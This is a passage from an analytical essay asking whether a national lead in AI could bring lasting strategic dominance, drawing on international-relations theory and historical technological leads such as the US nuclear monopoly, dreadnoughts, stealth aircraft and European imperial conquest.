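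Wohlforth thinks major powers do not balance because they cannot succeed, while Monteiro thinks they mostly do not need to. A state with nuclear weapons can survive without matching the leader, so China and Russia can tolerate being weaker. In Monteiro's account, unipolarity lasts when major powers have this protection and the leader lets their economies grow. If the leader tries to hold back their growth, they have a reason to turn their wealth into arms.

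Evidence from 1991 to about 2015 fits both Wohlforth's view and Monteiro's, since China was outmatched but also safe. Their predictions would differ if a leader found a way to disarm other nuclear states. Wohlforth's reasoning suggests that those states would submit if the leader's advantage were large enough, while Monteiro's suggests that they would urgently try to restore their deterrents.

### Is balancing already visible?

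Joshua Shifrinson (2023), in the *Foreign Affairs* exchange *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, argued that unipolarity had already ended. He wrote that a great power has never needed to equal the strongest state. Austria-Hungary and Russia were backward in 1914 and still counted as poles, and the Soviet Union never reached technological parity with the United States. A state needs enough "good enough" technology to influence other powers in peace and fight them respectably in war, and he argued that China has it. Shifrinson also saw balancing in American behaviour. The US defence budget was approaching $1 trillion, officials and experts routinely warned that the country could no longer meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, and Washington was courting India and Japan as partners against China.

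Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) answered in *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* that this standard would make Ukraine a great power, because Ukraine has influenced other states' plans and fought Russia respectably. Iran and North Korea would have qualified in the 1990s, and the term "multipolar" explains nothing if it describes every world. They agreed that the United States faces tougher constraints than it did in the 1990s, but thought these minor compared with the dangers of the Cold War. In their worst case, Russia would keep about a fifth of Ukraine and China would take Taiwan, and neither gain would transform the balance of power.

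Brooks and Wohlforth are more convincing on definitions. America's courtship of India and Japan is also weak evidence for Shifrinson, because it shows the United States balancing against China rather than China balancing against the United States. Whether China's own military spending is balancing is less clear. Brooks and Wohlforth note that China has long spent a steady 2 percent of its output on its military, while the Soviet Union spent more than 10 percent throughout the Cold War. China's budget has grown enormously because its economy has, so the figures do not show a country straining to offset a rival. But Shifrinson's point about adequate technology holds even if China is not a pole, because a state does not need to equal a rival to avoid being dominated by it.

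In the same exchange, Anne-Marie Slaughter proposed the European Union as a pole. Its output was $17.8 trillion, and its members spent about $214 billion on defence in 2021, close to China's $242 billion in 2022. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that EU members disagree about which threats matter and that no European body can commit their forces quickly. In terms of the threshold, Europe has a large S and a low e.

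Bilahari Kausikan, a former Singaporean diplomat, objected that a state can be powerful because it controls something others need, whatever the size of its army. In 2023 Brooks and Wohlforth thought that even China's strongest option for economic retaliation, selling its American government bonds, would do little damage. But in 2025 China retaliated more effectively against American tariffs by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets. Some car factories had to stop work, and Washington lowered tariffs as part of a truce.

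### The premises applied to a lead in AI

Wohlforth's argument was about a country that led in everything, but a lead in AI may be a lead in only one thing. The gap in that one thing can still be immense. The United States has about 75 percent of AI computing by Segal's figures, so to match it the rest of the world would have to bring to bear three times the computing it has (an e of 3), which is impossible.

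National power includes much more than chips, so the threshold depends on how much AI counts. Suppose a state has 25 percent of every other kind of power and 75 percent of AI computing. If AI makes up a fraction w of all power, the state's total share is 0.25 + 0.5w. With e = 0.6, the state moves out of reach when w passes 25 percent. With e = 0.4, w needs to pass only about 7 percent, and with e = 0.8, 39 percent. Whether the lead looks decisive therefore depends on whether one expects AI to transform every weapon and industry soon, which implies a high w, or sees it as one useful technology among many.

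Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2016 that wealth converts slowly into military power. This protects a country that already has advanced submarines and satellites, because rivals need decades to copy them. But it also slows an AI leader that hopes to turn better software into better weapons, since people still have to build, test and crew them. If AI becomes good enough to do much of that engineering, the delay shortens for the leader and for any follower whose AI is adequate. American primacy would then lose some of the protection that the complexity of modern weapons has given it, and much would depend on how far behind the followers were. Leads in AI models are usually measured in months, whereas Brooks and Wohlforth's argument relied on a lag of decades.

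Distance does much less to preserve a lead in AI. Oceans cannot make a lead in software look harmless, and they do little to protect it, because a foreign intelligence service can try to steal a model or disrupt a data centre in Virginia without crossing the Atlantic.

How much neighbours fear a regional challenger depends on what it builds. Japan has good reason to worry about autonomous Chinese drones, and would probably respond by arming and moving closer to Washington. A Chinese data centre that trains a language model alarms Japan much less. A challenger could therefore build much of its AI capacity before its neighbours reacted, which it could not do with warships. It might even win friends by letting them use the resulting AI cheaply.

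The geographical argument also depends on which state leads. If the United States leads in AI, it still has its alliances, navy and distance from Eurasia. If China led, it would have the central position and nervous neighbours that Brooks and Wohlforth associate with failed bids for hegemony, and the second-strongest state would be a rich country with military bases nearby. By their reasoning, a Chinese lead should provoke far more balancing than an American lead of the same size.

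Wohlforth's premise about the status quo applies least well to AI. Governments grew used to American primacy over many years, and several profit from it. A state that used AI to seek a decisive strategic advantage would be trying to change the distribution of power in its favour, a strategy that Monteiro calls offensive dominance. It would then be more like the rising powers that provoked coalitions in the past than like the United States of 1999. If it also restricted its rivals' access to chips, as Washington has done to China since 2022, it would hold back their growth, which Monteiro argues gives them a reason to arm.

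## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union exploded its own on 29 August 1949. For the 49 months in between, only the United States had the bomb, and it soon came to see the Soviet Union, the second-strongest state, as its main enemy. The period is therefore a good test of the four conditions for dominance: the lead lasts, it converts into power, other states cannot offset it, and the leader can use it in time.

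### A small arsenal

At first the United States gained little military power from its monopoly because it had few bombs. The Department of Energy (1993) released figures that the government had kept secret for decades.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs built that year | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
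| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 |

Some reference works give higher numbers than the Department of Energy does. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 110 bombs for 1948, but the department's figures are probably more reliable because it inherited the records of the agency that built the bombs. Few people in President Truman's government knew the total at the time. In April 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled.

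The bombs were also hard to deliver. As Avey (2019) explains in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them from 1946 until mid-1948, and these could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In mid-1948 all the assembly teams together could prepare two a day, so preparing the 50 bombs in stock at the end of that year would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit the target. Half of the 303 runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy its target.

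### What war planners expected

A war plan of December 1948, code-named Trojan, called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, more than twice as many bombs as the United States then had. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon what such an attack would achieve. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, concluded that it would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and might kill as many as 2.7 million people. They did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and they thought most of its people would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe and the Middle East, though it would later run short of fuel.

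Even this forecast was optimistic, because Harmon's committee assumed that every bomb would get through and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. The typical miss in LeMay's exercise was more than three times that distance. The Soviet Union had also lost about ten times as many people between 1941 and 1945 as the committee expected the attack to kill, and it had won that war. The committee still called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and urged the Joint Chiefs to prepare to deliver as many bombs as possible early in a war.

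In Offtackle, a war plan of December 1949, American planners accepted that bombing would not stop a Soviet offensive. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, they expected the Western allies to lose continental Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945.

### How the Soviet Union offset the bomb

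Stalin responded with internal balancing. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he signed the decree that turned a small research effort into a crash programme. "Build the bomb," he told his scientists, "it will remove the great danger from us." He gave the project whatever it needed, even though the economy was in ruins. By Holloway's account, the first Soviet test still came 20 months after the target date the government had set in 1946.

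Espionage helped the Soviet Union build its bomb sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed that design. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on secrets. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the monopoly might have lasted until 1951, when the United States had 438 bombs, compared with 170 in 1949. The spies may therefore have done the United States more harm than a loss of one or two years suggests.

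Until the Soviet bomb was ready, Stalin relied on his army to deter the United States. American bombers could destroy Moscow but could not stop that army from reaching Paris. Avey puts its strength at 175 divisions, which could grow to 320 within 30 days of mobilisation. In March 1949 the British thought the Western powers could muster about ten divisions against a Soviet attack. American intelligence expected the Soviet army to overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some analysts thought two months would be enough. Some of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but Avey does not think the error was large enough to change this conclusion.

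Stalin also tried to reduce the bomb's political value. He said publicly in 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves. In private he called the bomb a powerful thing, and in 1950 he worried that a few bombs could destroy Moscow. At a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped the bomb would make the Soviet delegation more flexible, but Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was deliberately stubborn so that his government would not look afraid.

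### The wrong date for the first Soviet bomb

American analysts badly overestimated how long the monopoly would last. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces their forecasts from October 1946, when they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. The forecast got worse as they did more work, and by July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. They repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Burr found that they repeated it again on 20 September, although an American aircraft had picked up radioactive dust from the explosion on 3 September.

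British intelligence forecast the first Soviet atomic bomb for January 1951, which was closer to the actual date than the US military's guesses. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force guessed 1952, the Army 1960 and the Navy 1965.

The analysts' main error was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the best foreign ore and restricted exports of equipment for processing it. The CIA concluded from prewar geological surveys that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for a large programme. An informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, then reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year, and the only plausible use for so much was refining uranium. Steury writes that this calcium could have yielded as much as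 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts trusted the surveys over the informant. Meanwhile the Soviets were mining lower-grade but usable ore in the Urals.

The error also affected policy, because a government that expected its monopoly to last until 1953 had little reason to decide in 1948 what to do before it ended.

### Britain builds its own

Britain, America's closest ally, was unwilling to leave the bomb to the United States. It had put its own project aside in 1943 and joined the American one as a junior partner. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut off almost all sharing of nuclear information, even with Britain. In January 1947 a small committee of ministers under Clement Attlee, the prime minister, secretly decided to build a British bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had already told colleagues that he wanted a bomb with a Union Jack on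 top. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

This resembles what Layne calls leash-slipping. Britain cooperated with the United States, letting American bombers use its airfields during the Berlin crisis of 1948 and signing the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949. But in 1947 no treaty obliged the United States to defend it, and it had just learned that Congress could end a partnership with one vote. Britain chose to pay for its own bomb even though it was poor, still rationing food, and friendly with a country that already had one.

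### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. Its inspectors would have free access everywhere, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the controls were working.

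The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then discuss controls. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and halt its research while the United States still had its bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm with no means of checking that others had not armed. In July 1946, during the talks, the US Navy exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The UN commission adopted Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the proposals were never put into effect.

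Better terms might not have helped. Stalin had already ordered a bomb, and most historians think he would have trusted only a weapon of his own.

### Why the United States did not strike first

Some prominent people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then in opposition, urged the Western powers to force a settlement while only they had the bomb. This was the logic of preventive war, attacking now because one expects a worse balance later. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly recommended a war for peace in August 1950, and the government disowned his speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for offering to destroy the Soviet atomic plants. Truman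 then rejected preventive war in a broadcast.

The government had several reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. In 1946 and 1947, when the Soviet programme was weakest, the United States had about a dozen bombs, far too few to carry out even the attack that the Harmon committee later judged indecisive. It also lacked reliable intelligence on the plants it would need to hit. The committee warned that the Soviet Union could repair the damage, so a single campaign would only have delayed a Soviet bomb. To prevent one, the United States would have had to keep bombing for years or occupy the largest country in the world. Germany had invaded with more than three million men and failed, and the United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

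Public opinion also discouraged an attack. Western Europeans would have faced a Soviet invasion in response, and American voters wanted their soldiers home. Gentile, writing on postwar air power, notes that striking first offended a strong American ideal, so officials who favoured it tended to speak cryptically. It is hard to say how much these objections would have mattered if the military prospects had been better. A president with 800 bombs and a known list of targets might have faced a much harder choice.

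The historian Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89) gives the main reason not to dismiss preventive war as a fringe idea. He argued that American officials knew their nuclear advantage would run out, and that talk of such a war was common inside the government, especially in the Air Force. Changes in the nuclear balance affected the risks they were willing to take. In the winter of 1950 to 1951, with rearmament barely begun, they avoided widening the Korean War. By 1953, with a much larger arsenal, they were readier to escalate. That September President Eisenhower asked in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. By the end of 1954 his government had firmly rejected preventive war.

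Trachtenberg also distinguishes the nuclear monopoly from the American lead, which outlasted it. The United States had 841 bombs in 1952, while Burr writes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. American military superiority was therefore greater several years after the monopoly ended than during most of it. But by then even a successful American attack risked the loss of an American or British city.

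### Did the monopoly protect Western Europe?

The monopoly may be better judged by what it did for Western Europe than by whether it stopped the Soviet bomb. In March 1949 Churchill said that without the American bomb, Europe would already have fallen to communism. On this view, the monopoly gave Western Europe four years to rebuild with American aid, even though its armies were small and the Soviet force next to it was much stronger.

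The Berlin blockade is the best evidence. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the Western sectors of Berlin, hoping to stop the creation of a West German state. Avey shows that it carefully limited the confrontation. It began with minor harassment to see how the Americans would react, and it left the city's trade with the east partly open. Soviet officers never seriously interfered with the Western airlift, although they could easily have jammed its radar, and they kept working with Western officials at the centre that managed the air routes. Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 without having gained anything.

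Avey gives good evidence that the Soviets feared the bomb. Gromyko recalled that the prospect of even 10 to 15 American bombs alarmed the general staff, and Soviet intelligence expected the United States to use them in any war. But Avey admits that little direct evidence shows the bomb affected Soviet decisions during the Berlin crisis. Stalin had other reasons to be cautious, including his country's exhaustion and his enemy's far greater industrial reserves. The bombers that Truman sent to Britain in July 1948 could not carry atomic bombs, and Soviet leaders probably knew it.

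The effect on American policy is easier to establish. Holloway concludes that the bomb made the United States more willing to commit itself to Europe's defence in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. It also made the Soviet Union less willing to compromise in diplomacy and the early Cold War tenser.

After the monopoly ended, Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in September 1949 but agreed to it in January 1950, and historians disagree about why. Burr thinks the Soviet bomb emboldened him. Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China, because the Soviet Union had only enough plutonium for its second and third bombs by the end of 1949. If Burr is right, the monopoly had restrained Stalin more than the small size of the American arsenal would suggest.

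The monopoly plausibly helped protect what the West already held, but it did not get the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe or prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

### Nuclear threats across the whole record

The American monopoly is only one case and lasted four years, so broader evidence is useful. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the challenger using force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and others 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent, compared with 33 percent in all other cases. After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional strength, the stakes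 and past conflicts, having nuclear weapons made no statistically reliable difference.

They explain this by what the weapons can do. A state that wants a province, a hostage or a new government cannot seize it with an atomic bomb. It can only threaten terrible punishment, and carrying out the threat would harm it more than most demands justify. A state defending its own survival has enough at stake to justify that harm, so they think nuclear weapons deter better than they coerce.

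The main objection is that a government that fears a nuclear state may give way before anyone makes a threat, which would leave only the most stubborn targets in the data. Sechser and Fuhrmann ran a model that estimated both whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would work, and their findings barely changed. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Kyle Beardsley replied that this leaves out the earlier choice to build nuclear weapons, which ambitious or endangered states are more likely to make. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found that 30 percent of nuclear threats succeeded. They argue that a large nuclear advantage should help mainly when the threat surprises the target, because a government that sees a crisis coming can avoid it if it expects to lose.

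The data contain little about the American monopoly. Many of the one-sided cases are like South Africa's threat against Botswana in 1985, when nobody expected a nuclear attack. The list of failed threats by nuclear states includes none by the United States before 1964. Truman later suggested that he had driven Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with a nuclear threat, but Perkovich (2017), reviewing the book in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, points out that he never made one. The record of 1945 to 1949 therefore cannot show that an explicit ultimatum to the Soviet Union would have failed.

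### The shorter lead in hydrogen bombs

The Soviet test pushed Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one. The United States tested the first full design in November 1952, with a yield of 10 megatons, about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953 and a full one in November 1955. The lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts. Neither figure measures the gap in usable weapons, because the 1952 device weighed more than 70 tons and no aircraft could carry it.

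### What carries over to AI

Several features of the case have close counterparts in AI. Soviet scientists knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and a rival that sees an AI system perform a task likewise learns that it can be done. The Western powers tried to slow the Soviet Union by controlling a scarce input, uranium ore, as the United States now does with advanced chips. Spies can steal AI models and methods, and governments again have to guess at secret projects from indirect signs. Even without a bomb, the Soviet Union could also discourage an attack with a different kind of power, its army in Europe.

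AI differs from the bomb in other ways. The bomb had no commercial use and could not help anyone design the next one, whereas AI earns money and already does a growing share of AI research. The shortage of bombs and trained crews mattered greatly before 1949. A developer can copy a finished AI model in minutes, although it needs computing power to run each copy. The American government owned its bombs, but companies own the leading AI models and sell access to them around the world. The first Soviet test gave the nuclear monopoly a clear end date, but AI has no equivalent threshold.

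A state can also use AI for limited and deniable operations, such as breaking into a rival's computer networks, while an atomic attack was so destructive and conspicuous that Truman could hardly use the bomb for small aims. But the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons before 1949, whereas China and Russia can now.

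## Other technological leads: which eroded, which lasted, and why

Technological leads have lasted anywhere from a few years to a century. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and Britain's lead in battleship design after 1906 lasted about three. Britain's industrial lead lasted about a hundred years, and Europe's military lead over Africa and much of Asia lasted long enough for Europeans to conquer most of both.

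### Battleships

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*. Earlier battleships carried four heavy guns and many smaller ones, while *Dreadnought* carried ten heavy guns and was about three knots faster. According to Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, each ship of this type had the firepower of two or three older battleships. The new design made every existing battleship obsolete, and Britain had the most. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, points out that this helped Germany, after a weak start, gain on Britain, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon.

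German naval yards had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept drawing older designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, resisted bigger ships because their cost might break up the coalition that supported his plans. Even so, Germany commissioned its first comparable battleship, *Nassau*, in October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*. By 1911 German firms were making turbines as good as British ones, and six-inch Krupp armour resisted shells about as well as eight-inch British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets, by the figures Gilli and Gilli use.

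Britain kept its lead in numbers. It brought 28 dreadnought battleships to Jutland against Germany's 16, partly because Germany had cut its naval budget to pay for a land war against France and Russia. A follower can match the quality of the leader's best product and still have too few. In AI, a country with an equally good model but a fifth of the computing power could run only about a fifth as many copies.

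Germany also made more enemies by challenging Britain's lead than Britain had made by holding it. France settled its colonial disputes with Britain in 1904, and Russia did the same in 1907. Both feared the German army on their borders more than the British navy, as Levy and Thompson's findings would suggest.

### Horowitz on who can copy

British shipyards also sold dreadnoughts abroad. Brazil received one, *Minas Geraes*, in 1910, before France, Italy or Russia had any. That November its crew mutinied against flogging and threatened to shell Rio de Janeiro. Brazil had bought one of the best warships in the world, but its navy still treated sailors much as it had in the age of sail.

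In his adoption-capacity theory, Horowitz argues that a state's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on the innovation's financial intensity (how much it costs to acquire) and the organisational capital it requires (how far a force has to change its recruiting, training and operations). The more an innovation demands of either, the fewer states will adopt it and the longer its inventor will stay ahead.

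Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation. Few countries have copied the American carrier fleet since 1945. Many have instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten it, and others have sided with the United States or given up on naval competition. Nuclear weapons require a lot of money but little reorganisation. Their cost has fallen as knowledge has spread, so more states can now afford them. Many that could have built them chose American protection instead. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an established group to adopt, which Horowitz uses to explain why al-Qaeda took it up while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not.

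The organisational half of the theory is hard to test. Horowitz measured a terrorist group's rigidity by its age, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size was a better measure. A measure chosen after the fact can make almost any outcome look predictable, so the theory is most useful where an observer can judge an organisation's flexibility before it decides whether to adopt an innovation.

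The carrier case also shows one way states might oppose an AI leader. Governments that could not match American carriers still found cheaper ways to make them vulnerable. This kind of balancing would not show up in a count of the countries that build frontier AI models.

Training a leading AI model takes billions of dollars, but a ministry can buy access to one cheaply. The ministry's larger problem is then changing how its staff work, and a rich government may do that worse than a poor one.

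### Ding on industrial leadership

Britain led the world in steam power, iron and mechanised textiles from the late eighteenth century. To keep its methods secret, it barred skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater memorised the design of the latest cotton-spinning machines, emigrated anyway in 1789, and was running copies in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Britain's overall lead lasted much longer than its lead in cotton machinery. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain still made 23 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1880. By 1913 its share was below 14 percent, while the American share had risen from 15 to 32 percent.

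The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that such shifts are better explained by which country spread a general-purpose technology fastest through its whole economy. Most explanations focus instead on which country invented the most important new products and dominated the industries that made them. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses in almost every industry, but its economic benefits take decades to appear because each industry has to redesign its work around it. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, yet electric motors did not supply most of the power in American factories until about 1920.

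Ding's evidence comes from three periods. Britain had no clear advantage over France in science during the first industrial revolution, but it had more mechanics who could build and repair iron machinery. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the new chemical industry, while the United States spread machine tools and standard parts through many industries and became the most productive economy. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American firms adopted computers faster, and Japan never overtook the United States. Ding attributes each result largely to how many ordinary engineers and technicians a country trained, and less to its best scientists.

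In an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said he was not offering a complete explanation of Britain's rise as a great power. He asks how technology made Britain the most productive economy, if it did. Coal, colonies and the navy may still have mattered a lot. The American case is also hard to interpret, because in 1913 the United States had about twice Britain's population and a huge domestic market, which gave its firms more reason to invest in mass production.

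If Ding is right, a country could be first to build very advanced AI yet gain less from it than a rival that used slightly older AI in its factories, hospitals and armed forces. The gains would also arrive slowly enough for others to respond. Britain's rivals responded mainly by copying, buying British machines and protecting their own industries with tariffs. They did not form a coalition to stop British industry.

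### Stealth aircraft and precision weapons

The United States put its first stealth combat aircraft, the F-117, into service in 1983. No other country had one until China commissioned the J-20 fighter in 2017, 34 years later. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, credits the wider US lead in military technology with more than two decades of decisive superiority over regional opponents after the Cold War.

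Gilli and Gilli explain the long delay by the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each new part can fail or interfere with others, and a fault as small as three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil an aircraft's stealth.

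They argue that this changed imitation in two ways. A country now needs specialised laboratories, machine tools and experienced staff before it can use a foreign design. In the 1930s Germany went from having almost no aircraft industry to being among the world leaders in three years, but civilian factories can no longer switch to advanced weapons so easily. The most important knowledge has also become tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and cannot fully write it down. Slater could memorise how to build a cotton mill, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and a spy who recruited one of them would learn only a small part of what they collectively knew.

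China's hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China obtained the wreckage of an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999. It also spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. But an engine meant for its J-20 fighter exploded in a ground test in 2015, and more than twenty years after China began work on the J-20, Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the American F-22. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they note that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

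The US has had trouble reproducing its own military technology. In the 2000s it needed a material for the Navy's nuclear warheads that it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records and most of the experts had left, so remaking the material took ten years and cost more than $90 million. A 2017 study estimated that restarting F-22 production, which had ended only six years earlier, would cost $10 billion.

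Gilli and Gilli treat both Germany and China as starting from a low base, but in 1913 Germany made more than twice as much steel as Britain, and it already had Krupp and the world's best chemical industry. In the late 1990s China could build combat aircraft only from Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s, and its income per person was about a fortieth of America's. Some of the difference between Germany's three years and China's twenty therefore comes from how advanced the imitator was rather than how complex the weapon was.

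China has also made progress since 2019. EurAsian Times' *China's J-20 "Fat-Neck" Closes Gap with F-35* reports that an upgraded J-20 has flown with the powerful WS-15 engine, which China had struggled to develop. Erickson (2024), in *The J-36 and Shenyang Stealth Fighters*, describes two new tailless stealth designs that appeared in footage on 26 December 2024. Balestrieri (2026), in *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters*, compares that estimate with the 187 F-22s the United States built, though the United States has also built many F-35s and has better-trained pilots. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), however, calls the J-20's stealth unproven.

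Gilli and Gilli argued that China could not catch up cheaply or quickly, not that it would fail. A delay of more than three decades supports their argument, though their doubts about the engine now look dated.

Opponents also did not need stealth fighters to make American power less useful. In the interview *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority* (2019), Gady objected to the Gillis that an anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million, while the aircraft carrier it threatens costs more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli accepted the point but replied that China was also building carriers, fighters and submarines, so it evidently did not think missiles were enough. Still, the United States kept its lead in stealth fighters longer than it kept much of the dominance that lead was supposed to provide. Belfer Center's *The Great Military Rivalry* (2021) describes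 an American retreat within two decades from a strategy of primacy to one of deterrence.

Precision weapons spread faster than stealth did. In the 1991 Gulf War, only the American-led side could hit large numbers of small targets from far away. In 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq and briefly halved the country's oil output, an attack Washington blamed on Iran. Mauro Gilli told Gady that year that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded away. By 2024, Ukraine was making more than a million drones a year, most of them small and cheap. The Gillis' argument holds for a jet engine, but workshops can assemble some useful weapons from commercial parts.

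### Europe's conquests

Europe's technological lead ended in domination for many people in Africa and Asia. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), Daniel Headrick put the share of the world's land under European control, including former colonies, at 35 percent in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914. Steamboats carried troops up rivers, quinine protected them from malaria, and from the 1860s they had rifles that fired several times faster than muskets. At Omdurman in 1898, an army under British command killed about 11,000 Sudanese and lost 48 men.

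The conquered states seldom combined in time, and many of their people fought for the conquerors. About two-thirds of the British-led army at Omdurman was Egyptian or Sudanese. Technology was not always the main cause of conquest. The British took much of India before 1850 with mostly Indian soldiers, and some of their opponents had artillery as good as theirs.

Some states escaped conquest. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from European dealers, Italians among them, and destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. It stayed independent until Italy invaded again in the 1930s. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1853 and 1854, but no Western power tried to conquer it, and it used the next half-century to copy Western industry and arms. Gilli and Gilli note that in 1905, when Japan defeated Russia at sea, most of the Japanese navy's ships were still British-built. Within eight years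 Japan had warships larger and faster than Britain's.

European governments understood that arms sales could close the gap. In the Brussels Act of 1890 they agreed to restrict the sale of modern rifles across much of Africa. The agreement depended on rival suppliers keeping to the same rules. Today's limits on AI chip exports follow similar reasoning.

Several European states shared this lead. Britain, France, Germany and others all had machine guns and steamships, and none was more than a few years ahead of its neighbours, so they divided Africa among themselves and none dominated the others. The claim that the first state to develop advanced AI will dominate requires a gap between that state and its closest rival like the one between the British and the Mahdists at Omdurman. If two AI powers were close to each other and far ahead of everyone else, their position would be more like that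 of the European powers in the nineteenth century.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of an AGI race could completely dominate the losers. They add that losing would be much less frightening if the losers could resist together and catch up later.

### The cases compared

| Lead | How long it lasted | What ended or protected it | How others responded |
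|---|---|---|---|
| British dreadnoughts, from 1906 | 3 years in design; Britain stayed ahead in numbers through the First World War | German heavy industry could build the type | Germany copied it, Brazil bought it, France and Russia moved closer to Britain |
| British industry, from about 1780 | About a century | Emigrants, exported machines, larger rival economies | Copying, trade and tariffs |
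| American carrier fleet, from 1945 | About 80 years so far | High cost and difficult reorganisation | Submarines and missiles, or alliance with the United States |
| American stealth aircraft, from 1983 | 34 years until the first rival entered service | Complexity and tacit knowledge | China copied them, while allies bought the F-35 |
| American precision weapons, in mass use from 1991 | 20 to 30 years | Cheap electronics and satellite navigation | Wide copying, including by much weaker states |
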